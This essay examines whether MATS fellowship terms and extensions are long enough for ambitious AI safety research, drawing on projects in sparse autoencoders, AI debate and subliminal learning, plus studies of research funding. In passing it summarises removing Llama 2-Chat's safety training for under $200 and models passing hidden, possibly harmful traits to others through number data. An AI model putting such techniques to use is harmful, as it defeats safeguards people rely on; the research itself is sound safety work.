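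*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to every layer and added a test of cause and effect. The researchers gave a larger model sentences in which one person hands a snack to another, then edited its features to change which name it predicted. This took fewer and smaller edits than one standard method did. The paper came out in September 2023, and its reference list gives May 10 as the access date for the Conjecture report, so the work took at least four months, about twice the length of that summer's eight-week main phase.

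The paper also reports what didn't work. The advantage in interpretability shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last one. When the researchers replaced one layer's activity with the rebuilt version, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so some of their descriptions were useless.

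This project suited a short term because each autoencoder took less than an hour to train on a single graphics processor and scoring was automatic. Cunningham and colleagues hoped to contribute to a much larger goal, "enumerative safety", in which researchers would list all of a model's features and use the list to guarantee that the model would not, for example, deceive people.

### Interpretable features and useful ones

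The project's paper had 1,062 citations by August 2026, according to MATS's *Summer 2023*. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites attempts to use the method to filter training data, retrieve documents, strengthen refusals and remove knowledge from models.

The survey separates the usefulness of sparse autoencoders from the interpretability of their features. Cunningham and colleagues had mostly measured interpretability, and later tests of usefulness were disappointing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues built detectors for 113 datasets, under difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabeled data. Sparse autoencoder features sometimes helped on a single dataset, but adding them to ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported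 that simple linear probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and made the autoencoders a lower priority.

These tests are somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders, which might turn up a concept nobody had thought to look for, while a probe needs labeled examples of what it is meant to find. But anyone who hoped in 2023 that a complete list of features would soon rule out deception has reason to be less hopeful now.

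To some extent, the narrow result probably did replace the larger question. Interpretability scores and reconstruction errors gave researchers numbers they could improve every few weeks, which made it easy to put off asking whether the features were useful. Someone could have run a crude comparison with a linear probe in 2023, although a 70-million-parameter model is too weak to reveal much about detecting deception.

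The fellowship's deadline isn't much to blame, though. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also repeated the Conjecture experiment by the time Cunningham and Riggs published theirs. In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al.) reported interpretable features from a one-layer model. About two dozen people at Anthropic, which had no ten-week term, had chosen nearly the same problem. The field would probably have gone in this direction without MATS, so MATS deserves only part of the credit for the research that followed.

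### A debate project that changed its question

Debate is one proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than people do. Two models argue for different answers, and a less capable judge picks one. Proponents hope that a false argument will be easier to spot when an opponent is trying to expose it.

Akbir Khan of University College London, who was not one of the MATS fellows, led this project. Two MATS fellows, John Hughes and Dan Valentine, worked on it with their mentor, Ethan Perez. The mentorship began in summer 2023, according to MATS's *John Hughes* page.

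The team's first approach failed. A co-author posting as Dan Molloy recalled that the debaters and the judge originally had the same information, and the debates were meant to help the judge answer questions better than it could alone. Models weaker than GPT-4 were poor judges. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, the transcript mostly added noise on questions it could already answer, and the debaters couldn't produce good arguments on questions it couldn't.

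After a few weeks the team dropped this version and switched to reading comprehension. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine. The judge now lacked information rather than ability, which made the problem much easier to study.

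The abandoned version is also the best-documented case here of a fellowship project shrinking. Molloy regarded the failure as weak evidence against debate, since the team had tried for only a few weeks and hadn't trained any models for it. More time or more capable models might have helped. Molloy wanted someone to retry the original setup once GPT-5 existed, with GPT-4 as the judge, and said that a failure on tasks where GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 would count against debate.

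The new version also needed a lot of time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) lists the start dates of ten experiments with human judges, seven of which are in the table below.

| Start date | Purpose or change | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| November 9, 2023 | First test with human judges, using GPT-4 | 567 |
| November 15 | Switch to GPT-4-Turbo | 152 |
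| November 30 | Short and long arguments compared | 578 |
| December 7 | Transcript length made equal across methods | 318 |
| December 20 | Main test, with 47 questions | 953 |
| January 10, 2024 | Judges see no arguments | 480 |
| January 12 | Weaker debaters | 519 |

The experiments with people ran for about eleven weeks, until January 26. That is longer than a ten-week term, even without counting the work needed to get the debates running. The fellows could not have produced the main results during the eight-week main phase, because OpenAI did not release GPT-4-Turbo until November, after that phase had ended. Khan and colleagues posted the paper on February 9, 2024, roughly six to eight months after the fellows began, and revised it until July.

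The main comparison was with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The researchers had a model write up to about 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model found most convincing. In consultancy, the same technique made judges less accurate, because it helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. The consultancy result is arguably more important, since developers will train future models to be persuasive whether or not they use debate.

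Judges usually got a debate wrong because the debater arguing for the right answer made a weak case. In 67% of these errors, that debater had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. Better debaters might therefore improve the results.

Molloy agreed with a reader that debates about a hidden passage were a narrow test of the original question. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may differ from their supervisors in reasoning ability as well as information. A human supervising a much more intelligent system may have all the documents and still be unable to follow the argument. Khan and colleagues also note that their debaters could show the judge verified quotations, and that actually deceptive models might behave differently.

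The smaller project was also useful in its own right. If debate had not helped judges even when one side could quote the decisive passage, it would have looked very unpromising for harder problems. An earlier study, described by its presenter in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, had shown that debate helped judges when the debaters were people, but had found no benefit when they were language models. Khan and colleagues showed that debate between language models could also help judges.

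The paper won a best paper award at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in 2024. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming later repeated a cheaper version of the experiment for an online course, without making the debaters more persuasive. By then, according to Molloy, a MATS stream from New York University had also begun testing debate on other kinds of question. The paper therefore led to at least some work on its most important limitation, the narrow range of questions it covered.

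### An artificial experiment with a surprising answer

Subliminal learning is a well-known result from the Anthropic Fellows Program. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers. The second model named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards, although the training data never mentioned owls.

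Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed suspicious numbers. The effect disappeared when the two models started from different base models. The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, a model trained to imitate another with the same starting point will move toward it, whatever the data is about.

The larger question is whether developers can make it safe to train one model on another's output by filtering it. Most researchers would have thought it very unlikely that a preference could spread through numbers at all, so one clear demonstration changed their view a great deal. A preference for owls looks like an even worse proxy for the larger question than many small, clean problems. But it didn't matter much that the experiment was artificial, because it tested whether a preference could spread this way.

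The paper appeared in July 2025. Both first authors were in the Anthropic program, whose pilot lasted six months, so the project is little evidence of what fellows can do in ten weeks. At most, it shows that a longer program can also produce a small experiment and that small experiments can be very valuable.

### Five weeks spent looking for an idea

Alex Cloud, the first author of that paper, was mentoring at MATS by early 2026. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, written by a fellow on the team Cloud ran with Alex Turner, describes a project from that January to March. The team spent about five of its twelve weeks exploring ideas and running small tests to identify the ideas that were likely to fail. The fellow had the impression that most other teams spent two weeks at most on this stage.

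By the earlier estimate, that left about 4.3 weeks for research instead of 8.3, slightly less than an eight-week term with a quick start would leave. The fellow accepted this and thought the long search was "really cool".

It may have been a good trade. The fellow would have pursued two more dead ends, but learned over dinner that other people were already working on those ideas. At the weekly meeting with the mentors, the fellow sometimes found out that a full day's work could never have worked out, which was unpleasant but much better than discovering it in week 10.

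The fellow and a teammate finished a paper and submitted it to NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference, after the main phase. Although that phase lasted twelve weeks and AI agents wrote most of the code, the paper was not yet in the form the fellow wanted, so the fellow planned to add stronger results during the extension.

Compute also affected how much the pair could do. MATS budgeted $1,000 a week for each fellow, and the pair asked for another $3,000 in total. The fellow could see results the same day by running 32 processors for half an hour instead of two processors overnight. A few fellows doing reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 over the three months. MATS doubled the weekly budget for the next cohort to encourage more ambitious projects. For some experiments, the larger budget may help as much as an extra week or two.

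The fellow tried supervising four substantial experiments at once, and all four had serious logical flaws. Supervising two at a time worked better.

### When the decisive work happened

The sparse autoencoder project came closest to getting its decisive result within a short term, but it had a head start of at least several weeks. The debate project got its main results months after the term, using a model that didn't exist while the term was running. None of these projects went from a first idea to a finished paper in ten weeks.

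At the end of the main phase, one of the two 2023 projects had a promising but preliminary comparison, and the other perhaps had an early experiment with older models. Neither would have looked like one of the most successful projects of the cohort, which is a good reason not to judge fellows too harshly by what they can show at a symposium.

Some important projects need much less. In the same summer, the MATS fellow Simon Lermen and two colleagues studied whether people could remove the safety training from a model with public weights. According to MATS, they removed it from the largest Llama 2-Chat model, which has 70 billion parameters, using one graphics processor and less than $200. The altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests and kept its general abilities. The problem was small and clean, but the answer bears directly on whether a company should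 release a dangerous model's weights. The experiment needed no proxy, because the people a developer would worry about could do the same thing.

It is harder to say how much of each paper is the fellows' work. Cunningham was the only one of the sparse autoencoder paper's five authors listed under MATS. Khan led the debate project, Hughes ran its experiments with language models, Valentine ran those with people, and Perez supplied many of the ideas. For another well-known paper from that summer, on reading and controlling concepts inside models, MATS names two fellows among 21 authors. A fellow who joins a large project like this can contribute to something too big for one term. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the technical and safety features of AI agents already in use, was led by a fellow who also developed the method and led the data collection.

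### The projects nobody hears about

All of these projects attracted attention or at least led to a paper. The same MATS list shows 1,062 citations for the sparse autoencoder paper and six for a paper on how a model learns to handle German text. Citation counts strongly affect which projects people write about. Even the abandoned version of the debate project is on record mainly because its replacement did so well.

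Studying only famous papers can make persistence look much more rewarding than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 100 fellows keep working on a difficult project for eight months, while 60 finish something modest in ten weeks. Four of the 40 produce a famous paper and the other 36 produce nothing. Of the 60, 30 publish a useful result, but none of these results becomes famous. Someone who studied only the famous papers would find that every one took eight months, and might advise all fellows to persist without knowing that this would have been bad advice for 36 of the 40 who did.

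The histories also can't show how the term length affected projects that were never published. A fellow who dropped an important question in week 3 and published nothing has little reason to write about it.

MATS could get a much less biased set of histories from its own records. According to MATS, fellows in summer 2025 based their spotlight talks on their mid-program research plans. MATS could pick 20 of that summer's projects at random and compare each plan with the project's poster and with what the project had produced a year later. It could then ask each fellow what changed and why, starting with those whose projects had produced nothing by then.

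## Whether extensions lead to more ambitious projects

Most MATS fellows now stay on after the main phase, with funding for another six to twelve months. The extra time could let them finish the project they have already chosen. It could also let them choose a harder one in week 1, if they are confident they will have time to finish it. There is fairly good evidence for the first effect, while the second is plausible but mostly untested.

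### The spring 2024 extension

According to a retrospective by MATS, the extension that followed MATS's winter 2023-24 term lasted nearly four months, from April 1 to July 25, 2024. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied, and the previous extension had 26 fellows. If all 36 came from the winter cohort of 63, a little over half of that cohort stayed on. All 36 worked full-time, and none dropped out.

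About 45% of them worked in London, 11% in Berkeley and the rest remotely. Visas were one reason to leave Berkeley, because the United States typically limited visits by non-citizens to about three months, while researchers could spend up to six months in London. The US limit may also help explain why the main phase is so short. Under the visa waiver that MATS described to applicants in 2025, a visitor could stay for up to 90 days, and a twelve-week term lasts 84 days. MATS now sponsors J-1 visas, so the limit should matter less.

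The findings come from small surveys, some interviews and the impressions of MATS staff. Sixteen fellows, mostly in London, answered a survey near the end of the extension, and 18 answered a survey or gave an interview about five months after it. At most half of the fellows took part in each round, and those who were struggling had less reason to reply.

About 75% of the extension fellows published their research in some form, which is a fairly low bar because it includes blog posts and codebases as well as papers. The share with conference papers is more informative, but MATS reports it inconsistently. In its summary, 57% of the fellows who published had a paper accepted at a conference, while in the main text about 57% of the whole cohort had a peer-reviewed paper.

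For a cohort of 36, the two versions work out like this:

| | 57% of those who published | 57% of the whole cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows who published anything | 27 | 27 |
| Fellows with a conference or peer-reviewed paper | About 15 | About 21 |
| Share of the cohort | 43% | 57% |

The difference is five or six people, which is enough to change whether most extension fellows got a paper through peer review. MATS doesn't say whether it looked up the publications of all 36 or relied on the 18 who replied later. It also doesn't say whether it counted workshop papers, which are usually shorter and easier to get accepted than main-conference papers. A workshop on mechanistic interpretability was one of the cohort's main targets.

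MATS asked fellows how satisfied they were with their output compared with their initial goals. They split evenly between feeling below, at and above their expectations, with only five or six people in each group. One might expect more disappointment if most of them had taken on very hard problems, but a fellow could exceed a modest goal or fall short of an ambitious one, and nobody recorded how ambitious the goals were.

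### Finishing the same project

Almost all the fellows stayed to continue research they had already begun. They felt they had only started to build momentum in the ten weeks and were far from publishable results. Many said the extension is often the only stage when a fellow produces work that outsiders can assess. MATS describes the extension as a move from exploration to execution, with fewer events and more time to finish experiments and write them up as papers.

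By the earlier estimate, a ten-week term leaves about 6.5 weeks for research. If a tenth of an extension goes to events, job applications and other interruptions (a guess), a four-month extension adds about 15 weeks of research, a six-month one 23 and a twelve-month one 47. A fellow in the spring 2024 extension would have had more than three times as much research time as someone who left after the main phase, and a fellow who stays for a year now has about eight times as much.

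A fellow who spends the whole extension on the original project will probably make the results more convincing without broadening the question much. In the lie-detection example, 15 more weeks would be enough to add detectors and model organisms, but the code, data and scoring would still be built around lies rather than deception in general. Changing that would mean starting again, which few people want to do halfway to a paper.

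Conference deadlines made starting a new project even less attractive. NeurIPS papers were due on May 22, about seven weeks into the extension, and interpretability workshop papers were due a week later. MATS found that these dates tended to be important milestones and influenced what fellows focused on. After the ten-week term, a fellow who aimed for NeurIPS had only about seven weeks until the next deadline. The eight weeks after the workshop deadline were a better time to start something new, but MATS doesn't report how many fellows did.

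Some fellows wanted the program and the scope of its projects to fit the conference calendar more closely. MATS staff also thought many fellows would benefit from planning around conference deadlines, because they tended to get absorbed in day-to-day tasks. Such planning is sensible for a fellow who keeps adding experiments and needs to stop, but choosing projects to fit those deadlines would be a mistake, because the conference calendar would then determine the size of the question much as the ten-week term does now.

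Mentors were also less involved than in the main phase. Former fellows advised later ones to plan for "potential mentor absence" and to agree in advance on what support to expect. Research managers made up for some of this, especially by helping with conference submissions, and fellows found the managers more helpful than in the main phase. One fellow credited a research manager with helping turn crackpot ideas into solid results.

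An extension with less mentoring suits a project that mainly needs finishing. A harder project needs more of the mentor's judgment about which obstacles can't be overcome, so a fellow who starts a difficult question in the extension may get too little advice, even with plenty of time.

Some fellows used the extension to explore. One of them, Sara Price, thought it was the most valuable part of MATS because it was less structured and left more time for independent exploration and for working with people from other streams. Others felt isolated without their cohort or had trouble with motivation. How useful an extension is for exploring probably depends on the person. Price's experience suggests that not every extension is just four months of editing after ten weeks of experiments.

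Worries about jobs give fellows a reason to favor publishable projects over more ambitious ones. At least 60% of respondents to the final survey were worried about whether they had enough experience for technical roles, including the research experience needed to be credible. Five months after the extension, three of the 18 respondents had no paid position, and six were doing independent research. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company's safety team and had done so. A paper on any topic is therefore valuable to a fellow. For the same reason, MATS resolved to keep encouraging publications and "legible outputs".

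Short terms might also produce larger projects if each cohort continued the last one's work, since fellows could then pursue a two-year question without anyone staying for two years. In one case, a group of new fellows was extending a former fellow's research without knowing that person, and MATS staff thought an early introduction could have saved the group several weeks. MATS thought such introductions were feasible when one research manager handled both projects, but difficult across whole cohorts.

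### Alumni with and without an extension

MATS grouped respondents to the 2025 alumni survey by the last phase they attended, which allows a rough comparison between people who left after the main phase and people who stayed.

| Cohort | Extension | Respondents | Any publication | Paper at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | No | 11 | 64% | 36% |
| Summer 2024 | Yes | 12 | 83% | 50% |
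| Winter 2024-25 | No | 10 | 70% | 30% |
| Winter 2024-25 | Yes | 20 | 75% | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | No | 15 | 40% | 13% |
| Summer 2025 | Yes | 18 | 33% | 22% |

The summer 2025 fellows had barely finished the main phase when MATS ran the survey, so their extensions can't have had much effect yet. In the two earlier cohorts, 25 of the 32 people who stayed for an extension had published something (78%), compared with 14 of the 21 who left (67%). That gap could easily be chance. MATS also tends to extend fellows whose projects are going well, which would produce a gap even if the extra months didn't help. But the people who stayed had been out of the program for less time when surveyed, so the comparison may slightly understate the effect of extensions.

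The gap is surprisingly not larger. Most fellows say they are far from publishable results when the main phase ends, yet two-thirds of the respondents who left at that point published something. Some probably finished their projects in the evenings, in a new job or on their own grant, and fellows who published may have been more likely to answer the survey. If many fellows would finish a small project without an extension, the best use of the extra months is a project they could not have finished otherwise.

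### Choosing a harder project at the start

An extension can affect a fellow's choice of project in week 1 only if the fellow expects the extension. How confident the fellow has to be depends on how the more ambitious project compares with one that fits in ten weeks.

A clean project is worth 1, and a fellow finishes it within the term with probability 0.9. A hard project is worth 4, but a fellow finishes it within the term with probability only 0.1. If the hard project is unfinished and the fellow gets an extension, the probability of finishing it then is 0.4. Unfinished projects are worth nothing. Let *p* be the chance that a fellow with an unfinished hard project gets an extension. The expected values are:

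- Clean project: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- Hard project: (0.1 × 4) + (0.9 × *p* × 0.4 × 4) = 0.4 + 1.44*p*

The hard project is the better choice when 0.4 + 1.44*p* is greater than 0.9, which happens when *p* is above about 0.35.

| Chance of an extension if the hard project is unfinished | Value of the hard project | Value of the clean project |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 35% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
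| 80% | 1.55 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.84 | 0.90 |

Choosing the hard project would be a bad mistake without extensions, but with an 80% chance of getting one, the hard project is worth about 70% more than the clean one. The prospect of an extension could therefore change what fellows work on before any of them receives one.

The fellow may still choose the clean project. At *p* = 0.8, someone with the hard project has a 61% chance of ending up with nothing, compared with 10% for the clean project. If 100 fellows all chose hard projects, about 39 would finish, and their results would be worth 155 in total, compared with 90 for 100 clean projects. A program or funder would therefore do better with the hard projects. But each fellow has only one first project and may need a job soon after it, so choosing the clean project can be sensible even for a fellow who understands the calculation.

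The model's most important omission is that a fellow with a clean project can also get an extension. Suppose that fellow has a 90% chance of one and would use it to add 0.5 to the project's value, for example by repeating the experiment on stronger models. The clean project is then worth 1.35, and *p* has to exceed 0.66 for the hard project to be worth more. If the clean project's extension would add more than about 1.04, the hard project is worth less even if its own extension is certain.

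The fellow could also finish the clean project first and start the hard one in the extension. If that gave a 30% chance of finishing the hard project, this plan would be worth about 1.98, which is more than starting with the hard project could be worth in this example. Long extensions might therefore lead to more ambitious research overall while the projects of the first ten weeks stay as small as before. That would be a good outcome, but anyone who looked only at the symposium would miss it.

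It is unclear whether fellows use extensions for more ambitious projects. Neel Nanda writes in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* that fellows in his stream often take 3 to 12 months to finish their paper and sometimes publish a second. The second paper could address a much harder question or report another small result from the same code.

The model also assigns no value to unfinished work, although half of a hard project can be excellent training, and another fellow may be able to continue it. The 0.4 should also depend on how long the extension lasts. If a full year raised it to 0.6, the hard project would be the better choice whenever *p* was above about 0.23. Fellows are also likely to misjudge which projects are hard, since a newcomer's ambitious idea may be impossible, or someone may have already done it. The result depends heavily on the invented numbers, so the 0.35 is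 useful mainly for seeing which probability matters.

### The chance for a fellow with little to show

Extensions have become longer and more common. They lasted about four months in spring 2024 and four to six months under MATS's 2025 terms, and they now last six to twelve months. MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that about 75% of fellows continue, and put the figure at over 80% for autumn 2026.

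According to its program description, MATS accepts roughly 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension, which is hard to reconcile with these rates. For more than 80% of all fellows to get one, nearly all of them would have to apply. In winter 2023-24, about 79% of the cohort applied. If 90% apply now and MATS accepts 80% of them, 72% of fellows stay on, close to the 75% figure. About three-quarters is probably the best estimate for all fellows, and the higher figure may be the rate among applicants.

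Both rates are well above 0.35, but neither is *p*, because they average over all kinds of fellows, most of whom presumably have something to show by the time they apply. The relevant rate, *p*, is for fellows who chose a hard project and have only failed experiments and a better understanding of the problem.

That rate could be much lower. Suppose, in another invented example, that MATS accepts 95% of applicants with good early results. If 70% of applicants have such results, an overall rate of 80% means that MATS accepts 45% of the others. If 80% of applicants have them, it accepts only 20% of the others. A small difference in the share of applicants with good early results, which is unknown, therefore determines whether *p* is above or below 0.35. Fellows who expect to be rejected may also not apply, which would make the true chance for someone in that position even lower.

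The criteria for extensions have changed in a way that should help ambitious projects. In spring 2024 fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, a research plan that alumni and other contractors rated highly, and money from an outside funder, generally the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. In 2025 MATS still required fellows to secure funding midway through the program, but it usually deferred to mentors on who should stay. It expected that funders would probably ask for the mentor's endorsement as well.

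Under those rules, a fellow had to persuade a funder after about three weeks of gathering evidence. By then a straightforward project might have its first graph, but a hard one might have only a list of failed attempts, and a funder who has never met the fellow can't easily tell whether the problem is difficult or the fellow is slow. This may have been less of a problem in practice, because some funders like ambitious proposals. Still, a cautious fellow would have wanted a result by week 5.

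MATS now arranges the stipend, housing and compute for extensions itself. MATS says a fellow needs a strong research project and a mentor's endorsement to get an extension, and that it also considers other information it has. Fellows therefore have fewer people to persuade, and the mentor, who has watched the work every week, can explain why there is no result yet.

Whether extensions lead to more ambitious projects depends largely on what "strong" means. A fellow who spends ten weeks finding out why four approaches to an important problem fail has arguably shown more ability than one who gets a tidy result on a minor problem. MATS also describes the extension as open to fellows who demonstrate "strong research potential", which would favor the fellow with the failed approaches more than a rule about strong projects would. Fellows can't respond to a generous policy they don't know about,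 so if MATS wants them to take on harder problems, it should tell them in week 1 that a well-reasoned failure can earn an extension, and publish how often it has.

Mentors are probably more patient with hard problems they suggested themselves than with those their fellows proposed. A mentor who suggested a question and expected it to take a year won't be surprised if it is unfinished in week 10. In the stream that Anthropic's mentors share, fellows frequently receive funding and continued mentorship after the term to complete their project, usually as first author or joint first author of a paper. A fellow who joins an ambitious project there has good reason to expect more time, much more than someone who brings their own ambitious idea to a lukewarm mentor.

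MATS could also remove the uncertainty for a few fellows by promising them in week 2 that they will get an extension, if their mentors agree that their questions are important and can't be answered in one term. The main drawback is cost. At the autumn 2026 rates of $7,680 a month for the stipend and $8,000 for compute, a six-month extension costs up to about $94,000 and a twelve-month one about $188,000. The stipend and compute for a ten-week term come to about $30,000, before housing, meals and staff. Each six-month promise would use money that could pay the stipends and compute of three new fellows, and some promises would go to people who turn out to be poor at research. A trial with five or six fellows would still be affordable, and they would have no reason to choose a smaller question to meet the deadline.

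### Residencies for experienced researchers

MATS has also opened a separate program for research that needs more time. The MATS Residency, which opened for applications in August 2026, supports up to 30 experienced researchers a year for 6 to 24 months. MATS says that foundational problems, such as overseeing AI systems whose work humans can no longer review, often need years of concentrated effort. Its guidance asks applicants for questions that take "years, not weeks, to pay off".

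This is close to an admission that ten weeks is too short for some of the problems MATS cares about most. The fellowship's projects aren't necessarily too small, because an organization can reasonably run one program to train newcomers and another for long problems. But a newcomer who arrives with one of the long problems is probably in the wrong program, at least until the extension.

MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes the Residency's three tracks. Bridge is for experienced people moving into AI safety from other fields, or changing direction within it. Anchor is a staff position of one to two years for independent researchers. Incubation is for people founding a new research agenda or an organization to pursue one.

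All three tracks still have a review every 12 weeks, the same length as the summer 2026 main phase. Applicants to Incubation must also write a plan for their first 90 days that includes the evidence that would make them revise, pause or stop the project. They don't have to finish anything by day 90, only learn enough to decide whether to continue. MATS also says in its description of the Anchor track that it doesn't want an arbitrary writing schedule to get in the way.

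A fellow with a two-year question could spend the ten-week term on the experiment most likely to show that the question is hopeless, and present the answer at the symposium. The experiment would be small enough to finish but still address the large question. It would also give the mentor a much better basis for endorsing an extension than a finished result on something else.

MATS may struggle to protect its residents from the same pressures. It wants them to take calculated risks without fearing unconventional outcomes, but it also expects every resident to leave with a substantial body of work that others can review. Someone who spends 18 months on an idea that fails will have to write up the failure well. Much will depend on how the reviewers react to a resident who has nothing to show after the second or third review. Nobody knows that yet, because the first residents are due to start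 in early 2027.

MATS credits its fellows with early work on agendas that became much larger, including sparse autoencoders and developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a model during training. Others share the credit for sparse autoencoders, but the examples suggest that people can start an ambitious line of research in a short program, even if developing it takes years and several institutions.

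The Anthropic Residency takes a different approach, offering placements of six weeks, three months or six months to professors in quantitative fields, technical founders and senior engineers. Its latest round of applications closed on November 22, 2026. Anthropic pays residents at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000, or roughly $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks, and doesn't require a background in machine learning. It reasons that as models improve, the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing is increasingly what matters most in AI research, and that senior people from other quantitative fields often have that ability already.

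If this is right, a short term limits newcomers mainly because they can't yet tell which questions are good, and a longer one would give them more time to pursue bad ones. This is probably partly true. A physicist who has run a laboratory for 15 years may need six weeks to learn what the open problems are but only an afternoon to see which of them is badly posed, while a first-time fellow might not see that in six months.

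However, Anthropic's residents will work on problems its researchers have outlined, so they will have limited room to use that judgment at first. The program also sets aside time for self-study, and its stated goal is for every resident to be ready for full-time AI research by the end, at Anthropic or elsewhere. The six-week placement seems designed more to introduce residents to the field, and perhaps to assess them for jobs, than to answer a hard question quickly. It is therefore weak evidence that experienced people can do ambitious research in less time than MATS gives its fellows.

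The two organizations disagree about whether hard problems mainly need more time or better judgment, but both offer these places to people with a track record. A newcomer at MATS still has to do well enough in the main phase to earn an extension before getting a long stretch of funded time. This order is reasonable because applications predict little, and testing someone by working together for ten weeks costs far less than a two-year grant. But the test favors people who produce something quickly. A fellow who would be excellent at two-year problems but mediocre at ten-week ones could easily fail it, and would then lack the body of work that the MATS Residency asks for.

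## What studies of longer time horizons in other sciences show

No AI safety fellowship has published an experiment comparing terms of different lengths, or fellows with and without a guaranteed extension. The closest evidence comes from studies of biologists, of professors considering hypothetical grants, and of volunteers running a simulated lemonade stand on a computer.

A guaranteed extension would give fellows more months of research. It would also let a fellow who reaches week 10 with only failed experiments keep their funding and put off looking for a job. A program could offer the extra time without this security, for example by setting a 20-week term but ending it in week 10 for fellows with no results to show.

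### Biologists with longer funding

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares 73 biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute appointed its investigators for five years at a time, tolerated early failure and let them change direction. NIH grants had shorter review cycles, and renewal depended more on delivering what the scientist had proposed.

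After weighting the comparison group so that its members' earlier careers resembled the investigators', Howard Hughes funding was found to raise the number of papers by an estimated 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by an estimated 96%. The investigators also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work.

We would expect people who take bigger risks to produce more hits and more flops. But the number of flops grew roughly in line with total output, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The result could reflect better-funded work as much as riskier work. Citation data also leave out the worst failures, because those never become papers.

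Howard Hughes funding was larger, longer and less restrictive than a standard grant, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Azoulay emphasized tolerance of failure, telling MIT News that a researcher has to believe that "short-term failure will not be punished".

An investigator at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute runs a laboratory with several projects and can let one of them fail, while a fellow usually has one project and a mentor for a couple of hours a week. The institute also picks people who have already shown that they can choose good problems, so giving them more freedom is less risky than giving it to someone in their second week in the field.

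### Longer grants and secure jobs

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate the effect of time. They asked 4,175 professors at about 150 American institutions to imagine receiving a research grant. The survey software randomly set the grant's size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. Each professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow, from a list of five: riskier projects, faster work, new directions, larger versions of ongoing projects, or more accurate results.

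On average, longer grants had no clear effect on professors' risk-taking. But when the grant's length doubled, the share who chose faster work fell by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 36%.

The effect differed between professors with tenure, a permanent post that is very hard to lose, and those without it. Doubling the length of a grant raised the share of tenured professors who chose riskier projects by about 3 percentage points. Among the others, it had no effect or, in one analysis, lowered the share by about 4 points. Tenure itself was associated with a larger difference. Given an average grant, about 59% of tenured professors would choose riskier projects, compared with 47% of the rest. Myers and Tham did not assign tenure at random, though, and tenured professors also differ in age, reputation and resources.

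Myers told Nature that for a professor on a one- or two-year contract, the choice between a five-year and a ten-year grant matters less than "performing in the next year or two". The professors without tenure were typically about two and a half years from a tenure decision or the end of their contract, so most of the extra grant time would have come after it was decided whether they kept their job.

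For a fellow, that decision comes at the end of the main phase. If Myers is right, extending the fellowship by twelve months instead of six will do little to make fellows more ambitious as long as they must first earn the extension with early results. Guaranteeing a six-month extension might do more.

Larger grants made professors slightly more likely to expand ongoing projects and slightly less likely to try new directions. Programs that hope a bigger compute budget will produce more ambitious research may find that fellows spend it on a larger version of the experiment they already have. The comparison is loose, though, because a fellow in week 1 has no ongoing project to expand.

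The main weakness of the survey is that nobody received a grant or changed their research. Only 3.3% of the people Myers and Tham emailed completed it, although the respondents' publication and funding records were similar to everyone else's. The professors also decided for themselves what "riskier" meant, so one might have been thinking of an unfamiliar method and another of a question that could take a decade.

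Fellows might respond more strongly than professors because they have less other funding. The professors had an average of about $430,000 in guaranteed research funding for the next five years, and would give up only about $57,000 of a $780,000 grant to have it for another year. Myers and Tham also found that people who could raise money easily cared less about a grant's length. A fellow with no other funding may be unable to continue the project without an extension.

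### When early failure ends the game

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested tolerance of early failure in a laboratory. Players ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe, color and price. In a letter, the previous manager described a decent strategy in the business district and admitted never having tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but a player who moved there had to change at least two other things before matching the old profits, so exploring usually meant a few periods of lower profits first.

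The main comparison had 293 players in five randomly assigned groups, which differed only in how they earned money.

| Pay | Early choices away from the business district | Players who ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods | 82% | 80% |
| Same, but the game ends halfway if early profits are low | 47% | 45% |
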